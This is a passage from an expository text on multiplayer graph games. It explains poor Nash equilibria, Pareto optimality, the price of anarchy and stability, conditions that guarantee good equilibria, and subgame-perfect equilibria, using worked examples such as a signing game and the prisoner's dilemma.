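Players can usually guarantee themselves little when many players share control. If we give one of player i's vertices to another player, the coalition gains choices and i loses them, so i's value can get worse but not better. A single vertex is enough to make it +∞, if i cannot avoid that vertex and its owner can send the token away for good. An inequality with +∞ on the right always holds, so i's inequality then rules out no plays. If every player's value is +∞ at all their own vertices, every play of the game is an equilibrium outcome, including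 the worst ones.

Suppose we change Main's game so that the target beyond v₁ counts for both players and the direct route costs 1,000 instead of 3. The route through v₁ now costs each player 2 and is an equilibrium outcome, but so is the direct route, which costs each player 1,000. Player 1's value at v₀ rises with the cost of the direct route to 1,000, because Player 2 still chooses the dead end in the coalition game. The threat of the dead end can therefore keep Player 1 on the direct route even at a cost of 1,000.

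The construction in the existence proof can itself produce a bad play of this kind. Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe describe a game in which Player 1 wants to get from A to C at low cost and has to pass through B, which Player 2 owns. Player 1 can move from A to B directly at a cost of 1 or through D at a cost of 5. At B, Player 2 can continue to C or return to A, each at a cost of 1, and wants a low long-run average cost per step.

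Since Player 2 could return to A every time, Player 1's value there is +∞, and both ways of getting to B are optimal in the coalition game. Depending on which one we choose, the construction gives an equilibrium in which Player 1's cost is 2 or 6. In the equilibrium with cost 6, Player 1 goes through D because Player 2 would respond to the direct route by always returning to A. The detour helps neither player, since Player 2's average is 2 in both equilibria.

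Brice's thesis illustrates this with a parking lot. Cars enter and leave through one narrow entrance, and a priority rule determines who goes first. If a car goes out of turn, all the others stop driving for good. This is a Nash equilibrium, since no driver gains by jumping the queue and getting stuck. But the same threat would also enforce a rule that made every car wait an hour at an empty entrance. The others can always block the way, so a driver's value is that of never getting through, and waiting an hour is better than that.

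## How poor an equilibrium outcome can be

In the parking lot, drivers put up with a pointless wait because otherwise they would never get out. Poor equilibria also arise in much simpler games. Brice describes two players, Adélaïde and Barthélémy, who can each sign a document, one after the other. Both earn money if both sign, and neither earns anything otherwise. They have the same interests, yet in one equilibrium they earn nothing.

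### The signing game

We can draw this as a graph with four vertices. Adélaïde is Player 1 and Barthélémy is Player 2.

| Vertex | Meaning | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 decides | to b (sign), to u (refuse) |
| b | Player 2 decides | to s (sign), to u (refuse) |
| s | the document is signed | to s |
| u | the document stays unsigned | to u |

Only three plays start from a. The token goes to s if both players sign, and to u, directly or through b, if one of them refuses. We can express the wish for a signed document with any of the five goals by giving both players the same target set T.

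| Goal | T | Result if the token reaches s | Result if the token reaches u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | {s} | both win | both lose |
| Safety | {u} | both win | both lose |
| Büchi | {s} | both win | both lose |
| Co-Büchi | {u} | both win | both lose |
| Shortest path, every weight 1 | {s} | both pay 2 | both pay +∞ |

In each case, both players prefer s to u and do not care how the token gets to u. Each player decides at most once, so memory makes no difference and there are only four profiles to check.

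| Player 1 | Player 2 | Token ends at | Who could gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| signs | signs | s | nobody |
| signs | refuses | u | Player 2, by signing |
| refuses | signs | u | Player 1, by signing |
| refuses | refuses | u | nobody |

Both signing and both refusing are therefore equilibria. If both refuse, Player 1 gains nothing by signing because Player 2 would still refuse, and Player 2 cannot change the outcome alone because Player 2 never gets a turn. As Brice points out, the players can do better only by changing their strategies together. Player 2's refusal is also a *non-credible threat*, since carrying it out would cost Player 2 money.

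The three-vertex game has a similar bad equilibrium, but there the players fail by waiting at vertex a forever. In the signing game a single refusal is final, so the example also works for safety objectives.

More signatories make the problem worse. Suppose n players sign in turn and the first refusal sends the token to u. If nobody refuses, everybody wins. If exactly one player would refuse, that player gains by signing instead, so the profile is not an equilibrium. If two or more would refuse, no player can get the document signed by switching alone, so the profile is an equilibrium. All but n of the 2ⁿ profiles are therefore equilibria, and the document is signed in only one of them. With ten players, everybody loses in 1,013 of the 1,014 equilibria. These counts do not measure how likely a signature is, because the definition of equilibrium does not specify how the players arrive at one.

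Brihaye, Bruyère and Goeminne (2021) start from the same observation, that a game can have one equilibrium where nobody reaches their target and another where everybody does. They conclude that we should look for "relevant" equilibria, which requires a way of comparing outcomes.

### Pareto optimality

The weakest way to compare plays uses only the players' own preferences. One play is better than another in this sense if it has a lower cost for at least one player and a higher cost for none. A play is *Pareto optimal* if no play from the same starting vertex is better. In the signing game, the play that reaches s is Pareto optimal and the other two are not.

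Brihaye and colleagues use this definition, which compares an equilibrium with all plays, including those that no equilibrium produces. Almagor and colleagues compare equilibria only with each other, so they call an equilibrium Pareto optimal if no other equilibrium is better. Ummels similarly calls an equilibrium of a win/lose game maximal if no other equilibrium has a higher payoff.

The second definition is much easier to satisfy. Every shortest-path game with whole-number weights has an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal among equilibria. To see why, we start from any equilibrium and keep replacing it with a better one for as long as one exists. Each replacement lowers some player's cost and raises no one's. Since costs are whole numbers or +∞, they cannot keep falling forever, so the process must stop. The resulting equilibrium can still be poor. If a game has only one equilibrium outcome,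 that outcome satisfies the definition however bad it is. From here on, "Pareto optimal" refers to the comparison with all plays.

Pareto optimality also does not determine how the players divide the costs. In a game of Almagor and colleagues, two players pass through n stages, and at stage i, counting from 0, their simultaneous actions determine which of them pays 2ⁱ. At the end, they can punish a deviation with a further cost of 2ⁿ for each player, which is more than anyone could have saved by deviating. Every division of the total, 2ⁿ − 1, is therefore an equilibrium outcome, including those where one player pays everything. With ten stages there are 1,024 such outcomes, all Pareto optimal because neither player can pay less without the other paying more.

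### Social welfare and the two prices

*Social welfare* combines the players' results into a joint score. Brihaye and colleagues use a pair of numbers, the number of players who reach their target and the sum of those players' costs. An outcome is better if more players reach their target, and ties are broken by the lower sum. In Main's two-player game, the equilibrium with costs 3 and 3 scores (2, 6), and the one with costs 2 and +∞ scores (1, 2). The first is better by this measure, although Player 1 prefers the second.

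A play with the best possible social welfare is always Pareto optimal. If another play were better for some player and worse for none, every player who arrived in the original play would still arrive. Either more players would arrive, or the same players would arrive at a lower total cost, and social welfare would improve in both cases.

Almagor and colleagues add up all the players' costs. If every player arrives in both plays, the sum ranks the plays as the pair does. If someone does not arrive, the sum is +∞, whether one player fails or all of them do. If the players' targets exclude one another, the sum is therefore +∞ for every play and cannot rank them. Goeminne's *Equilibria in Multiplayer Games Played on Graphs* gives an example where Player 1 chooses between two final vertices, one of which is Player 1's target and the other Player 2's. The sum is +∞ for both plays, whereas the pair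 is (1, 1) for both. Both plays are Pareto optimal, but only the one that ends at Player 1's target is an equilibrium outcome.

Where the sum is useful, we can express how much the players lose as a ratio:

price of anarchy = highest total cost of an equilibrium / lowest total cost of any play

price of stability = lowest total cost of an equilibrium / lowest total cost of any play

If there is no highest total cost among the equilibria, the price of anarchy is defined using the smallest upper bound on their total costs. Almagor and colleagues add an initial edge that costs every player 1 to avoid dividing by zero. The price of stability is at least 1, and the price of anarchy is at least as high. In their interpretation, the lowest total cost is what a central authority could achieve. The price of stability measures the loss without such an authority if the players still cooperate in following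 a suggested equilibrium, and the price of anarchy measures the loss if we cannot count on that cooperation.

"Anarchy" here means that everybody acts individually, as *Cities at Play* (2026) explains. The paper studies games in which people choose where to live. In one example, everybody ends up in the same neighbourhood with a total welfare of 2δ, where δ is a small positive number, although 1 + δ was possible. Because the aim is to maximise welfare, the ratio is inverted to (1 + δ)/(2δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 0.

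In the shortest-path version of the signing game, the best play has a total cost of 4. The price of stability is 1 because signing is an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is infinite because refusing is also an equilibrium.

### The price of anarchy has no upper limit

The ratio can be arbitrarily large even in games where every player reaches their target in every play, so the infinite ratio is not just a result of giving players who never arrive a cost of +∞.

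In the following game, t and t′ are targets for both players, and every edge costs each player the number in brackets. M is a whole number greater than 2.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 | to t (M), to b (1) |
| b | Player 2 | to t (1), to t′ (M) |

Player 1 can end the game at a cost of M to each player, or add 1 to each player's cost and let Player 2 choose between adding 1 more and adding M more. The players always have the same cost, which is 2, M or M + 1.

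| Player 1 | Player 2 | Cost to each | Who could gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| to b | to t | 2 | nobody |
| to b | to t′ | M + 1 | either player, by moving to t |
| to t | to t | M | Player 1, by moving to b |
| to t | to t′ | M | nobody |

Two equilibria remain. Each player's cost is 2 in one and M in the other. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2M/4 = M/2, so with M = 1,000 the players' total cost can be 500 times the minimum. M can be arbitrarily large, so no constant bounds the price of anarchy of all such games.

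In the bad equilibrium, Player 1 accepts a cost of M because moving to b would cost M + 1. In the previous section, a dead end deterred Player 1 from leaving a direct route that cost 1,000, but a threat only one unit worse than the direct route is enough.

For any particular game in which all the players' values are finite, these values limit the total cost of an equilibrium. No player's cost in an equilibrium exceeds their value at the start, so the total is at most the sum of these values. Here both values are M, and the bad equilibrium reaches this limit.

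We can use this to bound the price of anarchy by the size of the graph when every edge has weight 1. Under memoryless optimal strategies, the token cannot return to a vertex before it reaches the target, since it would then repeat the same cycle forever. A finite value is therefore at most |V| − 1, where |V| is the number of vertices. A player who does not start at their target has a cost of at least 1 in every play. So if nobody starts at their target and all values are finite, the price of anarchy is at most |V| − 1.

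The price of anarchy can also come within a factor of about two of this limit. We replace the edge of weight M from a to t with a path of M edges, and let Player 2's higher-cost option join that path at its first intermediate vertex. The costs stay the same, the graph has M + 2 vertices, and the price of anarchy is still M/2, so it grows in proportion to the size of the graph even without weights.

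### When even the best equilibrium is poor

In the games so far, some equilibrium was as good as any play. Brihaye and colleagues show that this can fail, even with two players who only count steps. They use the game from the previous section with vertices v₀ to v₄. From v₀, Player 2 can go to v₁ in 3 steps or to v₂ in 1. From v₂, Player 1 can go to v₃ in 1 step or to v₄ in 2. From v₁, v₃ and v₄, the token returns to v₀ in 1 step. Player 1 wants to reach v₃ or v₄, and Player 2 wants to reach v₁ or v₄.

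Player 1's cost is at least 2, and it is exactly 2 only if the token goes straight to v₃. The token is then back at v₀ after 3 steps, and Player 2 needs another 3 to reach v₁ or v₄, so the costs are 2 and 6. In every other play, Player 1's cost is at least 3. Player 2's cost is at least 3 in every play, and going straight to v₄ gives both players exactly 3. The Pareto-optimal costs are therefore (3, 3) and (2, 6).

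| Beginning of the play | Costs of Players 1 and 2 | Pareto optimal? | Who could gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀, v₂, v₄ | 3 and 3 | yes | Player 1, by moving from v₂ to v₃ |
| v₀, v₂, v₃, v₀, v₁ | 2 and 6 | yes | Player 2, by moving from v₀ to v₁ |
| v₀, v₁, v₀, v₂, v₃ | 6 and 3 | no | nobody |

*Costs (3, 3).* As we saw in the previous section, Player 1 gains by moving from v₂ to v₃, before Player 2 can respond.

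*Costs (2, 6).* Player 2 can reduce their cost from 6 to 3 by going directly to v₁ at the start. Player 1 cannot prevent this, because nobody else has a decision to make along the way. The same deviation works if Player 2 reaches v₄ rather than v₁ at the end, which also gives costs (2, 6).

Neither deviation depends on what the other player threatens to do, so no equilibrium has Pareto-optimal costs.

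The last row is the equilibrium outcome from the previous section. Player 2 goes to v₁ first because, if the token went to v₂ at the start, Player 1 would move it to v₃ and Player 2 would need at least 6 steps.

If Player 1 could make a binding promise to move from v₂ to v₄, Player 2 could go to v₂ at the start at no extra cost, and Player 1's cost would be 3 instead of 6. But once the token is at v₂, Player 1 prefers to move to v₃, and Player 2 knows this.

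In any equilibrium of this game, Player 2 must reach a target within 3 steps, either at v₁ or at v₄, because Player 2 has a value of 3 at v₀. Player 1 would not move to v₄, so the play has to start with v₁. After that, Player 2 may go back and forth between v₀ and v₁ any number of times, at 4 steps per round trip, before moving to v₂. The possible equilibrium costs are therefore (6, 3), (10, 3), (14, 3) and so on, and (+∞, 3) if Player 2 never moves to v₂. The lowest total cost is 9 in an equilibrium and 6 over all plays, so the price of stability is 1.5. The price of anarchy is infinite.

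We can make the price of stability as large as we like by lengthening the way back from v₁ to v₀ from 1 step to R steps. The play through v₂ to v₄ still takes 3 steps for each player, and the same deviations as before rule out both Pareto-optimal outcomes as equilibria. In the best equilibrium, Player 1 now needs R + 5 steps and Player 2 needs 3, so the price of stability is (R + 8)/6. With R = 100, Player 1 needs 105 steps instead of the 3 on the play through v₂ to v₄, and the price of stability is 18.

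If we write the long way back as a single edge of weight R, the weight needs only about log₂ R binary digits, so the price of stability can be exponential in the length of the game's description. Almagor and colleagues show that it is at most exponential in their concurrent games, which include turn-based games as a special case.

Their own example uses simultaneous moves. If both players choose 0 at the start, they enter a version of the XOR game in which one player pays 1 and the other pays nothing. If either chooses 1, both pay a large number W and move to a vertex s₃. They can leave s₃ for their target only if both choose 0 there, and otherwise each pays W again. The lowest possible total cost is 1, but no equilibrium passes through the XOR game, since the player who pays 1 could switch actions and pay nothing. In the best equilibrium, both players choose 1 at the start and 0 at s₃, at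 a cost of W each, so the price of stability is 2W. The price of anarchy is infinite because there is also an equilibrium in which both choose 1 at s₃ forever, since neither can leave alone.

With win/lose goals, the same problem cannot arise when two players have reachability objectives, but it can with three.

### Why the two kinds of failure need different remedies

A high price of anarchy with a price of stability of 1 indicates that players may settle on a poor equilibrium although a good one exists. A price of stability above 1 indicates that there is no good equilibrium for them to settle on.

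Goeminne uses almost the same graph to illustrate both cases. If v₃ is the only target of both players and every edge takes one step, one equilibrium takes the token straight to v₃ at a cost of 2 for each player. In another, Player 2 keeps moving between v₀ and v₁ because Player 1 would go from v₂ to v₄, and neither player ever reaches v₃. The players can avoid this outcome by choosing the first equilibrium, but no such good equilibrium exists with the targets and distances of the previous example.

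Suppose the players try to remedy a poor outcome by talking once before the game starts. In the signing game, they could agree to sign. Neither would have a reason to break the agreement, so they would not need a contract or an enforcer. The same is true of the game with costs 2 and M. In the game of Brihaye and colleagues, an agreement to go to v₄ would be worthless, because Player 1 would break it at v₂. Player 2 would end up with a cost of 6 and would have done better by going to v₁.

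A system designer could likewise give each component its strategy from a good equilibrium, and no component would gain by deviating alone. This works only if a good equilibrium exists and the designer looks for one instead of accepting the first equilibrium an algorithm finds.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of a game without a good equilibrium. Brice presents it as a game with simultaneous moves, in which two prisoners each confess or deny and their costs are the years they spend in jail.

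| | Prisoner 1 confesses | Prisoner 1 denies |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner 2 confesses | 5 each | Prisoner 1: 10, Prisoner 2: 0 |
| Prisoner 2 denies | Prisoner 1: 0, Prisoner 2: 10 | 1 each |

Whatever the other prisoner does, confessing means less time in jail, so both confess in the only equilibrium. The outcome is the same if Prisoner 1 decides first and Prisoner 2 sees the decision, which gives a graph with three decision vertices and four final ones. If Prisoner 1 denies, Prisoner 2 can confess and go free instead of spending a year in jail, so the play in which both deny is not an equilibrium outcome. Prisoner 1 would then get 10 years, and can avoid this by confessing, which leads to at most 5. After a confession, Prisoner 2 also prefers 5 years to 10. Both therefore confess and spend a total of 10 years in jail, when 2 were possible. Since this is the only equilibrium outcome, the price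 of stability and the price of anarchy are both 5.

In such cases, we have to change the game. In the game of Brihaye and colleagues, it is enough to remove Player 1's edge from v₂ to v₃. Player 1 then has to move from v₂ to v₄, so Player 2 can go to v₂ at the start and arrive after 3 steps, as quickly as by way of v₁. Player 1 also arrives after 3 steps in this equilibrium, which is now the best play in the game. Player 1 benefits from losing the option to move to v₃, because that option kept Player 2 from going to v₂ first.

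The price of stability drops from 1.5 to 1 because a good equilibrium now exists, but the price of anarchy remains infinite. Player 2 can still go to v₁ at the start and keep returning there, which does not increase Player 2's cost but means that Player 1 never arrives. The definition of equilibrium does not require Player 2 to choose the good equilibrium.

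## Games in which a good equilibrium is guaranteed

Removing one edge from the game of Brihaye and colleagues created a good equilibrium, but in another equilibrium Player 2 could still keep Player 1 waiting forever. A guarantee can therefore be that at least one equilibrium is good or that all of them are. If "good" means the lowest possible total cost, the weaker guarantee is a price of stability of 1 and the stronger one a price of anarchy of 1. In zero-sum games all equilibria are equally good, because each one gives the value of the game. The results below guarantee only that a good equilibrium exists.

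### Somebody arrives

Suppose each player wants to reach a target, either at all or in as few steps as possible, and at least one target is reachable from the starting vertex v₀. Brihaye and colleagues prove that there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains an equilibrium after every history) in which play reaches at least one target.

The proof uses the known fact that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists from every vertex. Suppose that none of those from v₀ reaches a target, and take any path from v₀ to a target. At the last vertex of this path, every equilibrium reaches a target immediately. So the path must contain an edge from some u to some u′ such that no subgame-perfect equilibrium from u reaches a target but one from u′ does. We combine an equilibrium from each of these two vertices:

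- The owner of u moves to u′, and everybody then follows the equilibrium from u′ that reaches a target.
- If the owner of u moves anywhere else, everybody follows the equilibrium from u.

Once the token is at u′, nobody can gain by deviating, because the extra step from u adds 1 to every possible cost. After any other first move, nobody can gain, because the players are following an equilibrium from u. Only the owner's choice at u remains. In the equilibrium from u, nobody reaches a target, so the owner's cost is +∞ and no deviation lowers it. If the owner moves from u to a vertex other than u′, the other players respond as they do in that equilibrium, so the owner still never reaches a target. The owner therefore loses nothing by moving to u′. The combined strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium from u that reaches a target, which contradicts the choice of u.

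The same step repairs the bad equilibrium of the three-vertex game, in which Player 1 stays at a because Player 2 would stay at b. From b, Player 2 going to c is an equilibrium. If Player 1 moves to b and Player 2 then goes to c, both reach c, and Player 1 loses nothing by leaving a.

In general, we cannot guarantee an equilibrium in which more than one player reaches their target. Suppose Player 1 chooses between two final vertices, one of which is Player 1's target and the other the target of nine other players. Player 1 chooses their own target in every equilibrium, so one player reaches their target although nine could have.

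### Somebody wins

The proof for reachability starts from a vertex where somebody has already won. A Büchi objective has no such vertex, since no finite history decides it. Brice recalls that subgame-perfect equilibria exist for Büchi objectives too, but their existence alone does not determine whether anybody wins in them. For Nash equilibria, we can instead argue from the condition for equilibrium outcomes, and this argument covers all four win/lose goals.

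Let ρ be a play from v₀ that at least one player wins. The players follow ρ until the token reaches a vertex from which some player can force a win. From then on, every player uses a strategy that is optimal from every vertex, so the player who can force a win does so. A player who loses could not have forced a win from any vertex visited before the switch, because the switch happens at the first vertex from which anyone can. They also could not have forced a win from any later vertex, because their own strategy would have won from there. The play therefore satisfies the condition for an equilibrium outcome. If no player can force a win from any vertex of ρ, then ρ itself satisfies the condition, and it has a winner by assumption.

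With safety objectives, we ignore players once the play has visited a vertex they must avoid. The rest of the argument is the same, so whenever somebody wins in some play, somebody also wins in some Nash equilibrium.

### Arenas where no move is final

An arena is *strongly connected* if the token can move from any vertex to any other. A server that can always return to its idle state meets this condition, but a dam that permanently floods a valley does not. Brihaye and colleagues prove a much stronger result for strongly connected arenas when players want to reach their targets in as few steps as possible: some subgame-perfect equilibrium visits every player's nonempty target set.

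We take a subgame-perfect equilibrium that visits as many players' targets as possible and suppose that it misses at least one. Let u be a vertex on its outcome by which all the successful players have reached their targets. We then consider a new game from u in which these players no longer have a target. Because the arena is strongly connected, the missed target is still reachable from u. By the previous theorem, the new game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that reaches at least one of the remaining targets. The players use the old equilibrium up to u and the new one afterwards.

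We have to check two kinds of deviation:

- *After u.* The successful players have nothing left to gain, and the others want the same as in the new game, so nobody gains by deviating.
- *Before u.* A player who leaves the path faces the same responses as in the old equilibrium, where deviating did not help. Staying on the path costs the successful players the same as before, and the others, who previously never arrived, can only do better.

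The combined equilibrium visits one more player's target than the supposed maximum, which is a contradiction.

If the players care only about winning and the arena is strongly connected, the proof is much shorter. Some play visits every target, and if the players follow it, everybody wins and nobody has a reason to deviate. The same argument works for Büchi objectives, because a play can visit every vertex infinitely often. It does not work for safety or co-Büchi objectives, because such a play also visits the vertices that players want to avoid.

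When the number of steps matters, we cannot simply choose a tour, because a player may leave it to arrive sooner. The theorem then guarantees arrival, but not a Pareto-optimal outcome. The game of Brihaye and colleagues with vertices v₀ to v₄ is strongly connected but has no Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

With n players and |V| vertices, the theorem also guarantees a Nash equilibrium in which every player arrives within n · |V| steps. We get it by taking the play of an equilibrium in which everybody arrives and removing every cycle during which no new player arrives. This never increases a player's remaining cost at the vertices that are left, and the values stay the same, so the play is still an equilibrium outcome. The token now visits no vertex twice between one arrival and the next, so each of these stretches takes at most |V| steps. The two-player game above has 8 vertices if we draw each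 step as a separate edge, so the limit is 16 steps.

The proof uses connectivity to ensure that the missed target is still reachable after the other players have reached theirs. In Goeminne's game with two final vertices, Player 2's target is reachable at the start but not after Player 1 reaches their own target.

A game on a strongly connected arena can still have an equilibrium in which no player reaches a target. If we replace the loop at c in the three-vertex game with an edge back to a, the token can get from every vertex to every other, but it is still an equilibrium for Player 1 to stay at a and Player 2 to stay at b.

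### Two players who only win or lose

With two players and win/lose goals, some equilibrium is always Pareto optimal, whatever the arena. There are three cases:

- *Both players win in some play.* Following this play is an equilibrium because neither player can do better.
- *Somebody wins in some play, but never both.* Some equilibrium has a winner, as we have seen. It is Pareto optimal because the other player could win only if the first player lost.
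- *Nobody wins in any play.* All plays are equally good, so every equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

Brihaye and colleagues prove this for reachability objectives, where the equilibrium can also be subgame-perfect. For Nash equilibria, the three-case proof also works for safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, because the existence of an equilibrium with a winner was the only step that depended on the objective. The two players may have different kinds of objectives.

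The theorem does not rule out an equilibrium in which both lose although both could have won, such as refusing in the signing game.

### Why three players are different

With three players, an equilibrium with one winner may no longer be Pareto optimal, because two players might have been able to win together. Brihaye and colleagues give a reachability game in which this happens. Player 1 first moves from v₀ to v₁ or v₂. Player 2 chooses the next move at v₁ and Player 3 at v₂, and the token then stays where it is.

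| Route | Decision at the second vertex | Final vertex | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| through v₁ | Player 2 | v₃ | Player 2 |
| through v₁ | Player 2 | v₄ | Players 1 and 3 |
| through v₂ | Player 3 | v₅ | Players 1 and 2 |
| through v₂ | Player 3 | v₆ | Player 3 |

Only the outcomes at v₄ and v₅ are Pareto-optimal. The outcome at v₃ is not, because Player 2 wins at both v₃ and v₅, but Player 1 wins only at v₅. Similarly, the outcome at v₄ is better than the one at v₆.

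The token cannot end at v₄ in an equilibrium, because Player 2 loses there and could win by moving to v₃ instead. It cannot end at v₅ either, because Player 3 would move to v₆. The only equilibrium outcomes are therefore at v₃ and v₆. Player 1 loses in both, even though Player 1 moves first and wins in every Pareto-optimal outcome.

Since the token stays at its final vertex, we can express the same preferences with other objectives. For Büchi objectives, the target sets stay the same. For safety and co-Büchi objectives, each player wants to avoid the final vertices at which they lose. The counterexample therefore works for all four win/lose objectives.

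The failure depends on the token being unable to leave a final vertex. If each final vertex had an edge back to v₀, the arena would be strongly connected. The token could go to v₄, return to v₀ and then go to v₃, and all three players would reach their targets.

On other arenas with three or more players, we have to check each game separately for a good equilibrium. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) studies this check for games with simultaneous moves.

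### The pattern that breaks the guarantee

Players may also distinguish more outcomes than winning and losing. Suppose a turn-based game has finitely many outcomes and each player ranks them without ties. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2014) identifies exactly which rankings guarantee a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The guarantee fails if there are three outcomes x, y and z that one player ranks x, y, z from best to worst and another ranks y, z, x. If no two players disagree in this way, every game with these rankings has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, provided that the set of plays leading to each outcome is sufficiently regular (Borel is enough).

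A game with two decisions shows why the pattern is harmful. Player 2 moves first and can end the game at z or let Player 1 choose between x and y. All three final vertices are targets for both players, and we can choose the following total costs:

| Final vertex | Cost to Player 1 | Cost to Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 3 |
| z | 6 | 4 |

If Player 2 lets Player 1 choose, Player 1 prefers x, which costs Player 2 more than z. So Player 2 ends the game at z in every equilibrium, although both players prefer y to z. The game with vertices v₀ to v₄ has almost the same structure, but Player 2's cost is the same whether the token goes first to v₁ or straight to v₄.

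If no two players disagree in this way, the outcomes can be sorted into layers that all players rank in the same order. Within a layer, any two players have either the same ranking or exactly opposite rankings, so the players form at most two camps over the outcomes in the best layer. Le Roux and Pauly treat each camp as a single player and all outcomes outside the best layer as a single bad outcome.

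The players then choose a play that ends in the best layer. A camp stays on this play as long as the opposing camp can force the bad outcome if it deviates. Once the camp whose turn it is can force a result in the best layer, both camps switch to their optimal strategies. The result is in the best layer, and it is Pareto optimal because any change within that layer that helps one camp hurts the other. If there is only one camp, its members follow the play they all like best.

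Two-player games in which each player either wins or loses fit this description once we break ties. We assume that each player, whether winning or losing, prefers that the other wins. The best layer then contains the outcome in which both win, the next contains the two outcomes with a single winner, which the players rank in opposite orders, and the last contains the outcome in which both lose. Any equilibrium for these rankings is also one for the original goals, because breaking ties only adds reasons to deviate.

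In general, a Pareto-optimal equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if some way of breaking the ties avoids the pattern. Le Roux and Pauly leave open whether the guarantee always fails when every way of breaking them produces the pattern.

### A common target

In the game with x, y and z, both players reach the target in every play, yet the only equilibrium outcome is poor. A common target therefore does not guarantee a good equilibrium. If the players also have the same costs on every edge, any minimum-cost path to the target is an equilibrium outcome, because no play has a lower cost for any player.

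At every vertex, the owner takes the first edge of a minimum-cost path to the target, choosing a path with the fewest edges if there are several. These strategies require no memory or threats, and they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium because the rest of the path has minimum cost from wherever the token is. The price of stability is 1 for any number of players, provided the target is reachable.

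Even with a common target and equal costs, other equilibria can be arbitrarily worse. In an example by Almagor and colleagues, a token starts at a vertex s, and in each round two players simultaneously choose a or b. If both choose b, the token moves to their common target. If both choose a, it stays at s. Each of these moves costs each player 1. If their choices differ, the token goes to a dead end and never reaches the target.

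If both players plan to choose a for k rounds and then b, they each arrive at a cost of k + 1. A player who chooses differently in any round sends the token to the dead end, so the plan is an equilibrium for every k. The lowest cost is 1 for each player, when k = 0, but k = 1,000 gives an equilibrium with a cost of 1,001 each. Choosing a forever is also an equilibrium, and neither player ever arrives.

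The three-vertex game has a similar series of equilibria without simultaneous moves, but they require Player 2 to make a threat that would also hurt Player 2. In the example of Almagor and colleagues, no threat is needed, because the rules send the token to the dead end as soon as the players' choices differ.

For each class of games, the table shows what some equilibrium achieves and how poor another may be. All classes are turn-based unless stated otherwise.

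| Game | Some equilibrium | Another equilibrium may be this poor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | gives the value | all give the value |
| Win/lose goals, somebody wins in some play | has at least one winner | nobody wins |
| Fewest steps, some target reachable | reaches at least one target | nobody arrives |
| Fewest steps, strongly connected arena | visits every non-empty target, within n · \|V\| steps | nobody arrives |
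| Two players, win/lose goals | is Pareto optimal | both lose although both could win |
| Three or more players, win/lose goals | may not be Pareto optimal | nobody wins |
| Rankings without the harmful pattern | is Pareto optimal | everybody gets their worst outcome |
| Common target and equal costs, also with simultaneous moves | takes a cheapest path | nobody arrives |

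## Whether stronger equilibrium notions exclude poor outcomes

Most of the results so far guarantee only that a good equilibrium exists, and poor ones may exist too. One response is to make the definition of equilibrium stricter, in the hope of excluding the poor ones. Three stricter definitions are common, and each excludes some poor outcomes but not others.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

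In the signing game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to refuse, but only because Player 2 makes a non-credible threat to refuse at b. The definition of Nash equilibrium allows this threat because the token never reaches b.

Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965 with a stronger notion of equilibrium. The *subgame* after a history h starts at the last vertex of h, and its costs are those of the whole play, including h. Each player's strategy also determines their moves in the subgame. A profile is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it gives a Nash equilibrium in the subgame after every history, including histories that the profile never produces. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because the subgame after the starting vertex alone is the whole game.

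In the signing game, Player 2 must now sign at b. Player 1 therefore wins by signing and loses by refusing, so both sign. With ten signatories, applying the same reasoning from the last signatory back to the first leaves only one of the 1,014 equilibria, the one in which everybody signs.

Subgame perfection also removes poor equilibria in two of the shortest-path games:

- In the three-vertex game, the equilibrium costs were 2, 3, 4 and so on, and +∞. At b, Player 2 can arrive in one step and gains nothing by waiting, so Player 2 moves to c immediately after every history. Player 1 then has no reason to wait at a, and only the cost of 2 remains.
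- In the game with equilibrium costs 2 and M, Player 2 would choose the cheap edge at b, so Player 1 moves to b and each player pays 2.

Players can still make threats that would not leave them worse off if carried out. In Main's two-player game, Player 2 cannot reach their own target from v₁, so choosing the dead end there does not make them worse off. Both equilibria of that game are subgame-perfect.

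We can describe the remaining outcomes with a condition like the one for Nash equilibria. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, start from each player's value in the coalition game, where the opponents may act against their own interests. They then find the payoff each player can force if the opponents accept only plays that give them at least their own values, and repeat this with the new values until they stop changing. The outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria are the plays that meet the requirements set by the final values.

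In the signing game with Büchi objectives, Player 2 can at first force a win from b, but Player 1 cannot force a win from a. In the next round, Player 2 no longer accepts a loss at b, so Player 1 can force a win from a by signing. Both players now require a win, and only the play that reaches s gives both of them one.

### Where subgame-perfect equilibria exist

When players want to reach their targets in as few steps as possible, a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists, as Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2012) proved in *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games*. We can show this by giving a player who arrives after k steps a payoff of 2⁻ᵏ, and a player who never arrives a payoff of 0. This preserves everybody's preferences, and each player's payoffs from two plays that agree for the first n steps differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ.

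For each n, we cut off the tree of histories at depth n and work backwards, as in the proof for Nash equilibria, to get a profile σⁿ that is subgame-perfect in the shortened game. Since each history allows only finitely many choices, some subsequence of these profiles converges to a profile σ, meaning that at each history the profiles eventually all prescribe the same move as σ. If some player could gain by deviating from σ after some history, the same deviation would also gain against σⁿ in the shortened game for large n in the subsequence. This is impossible because σⁿ is subgame-perfect there, so σ is subgame-perfect. The argument also works if the edges have positive integer weights.

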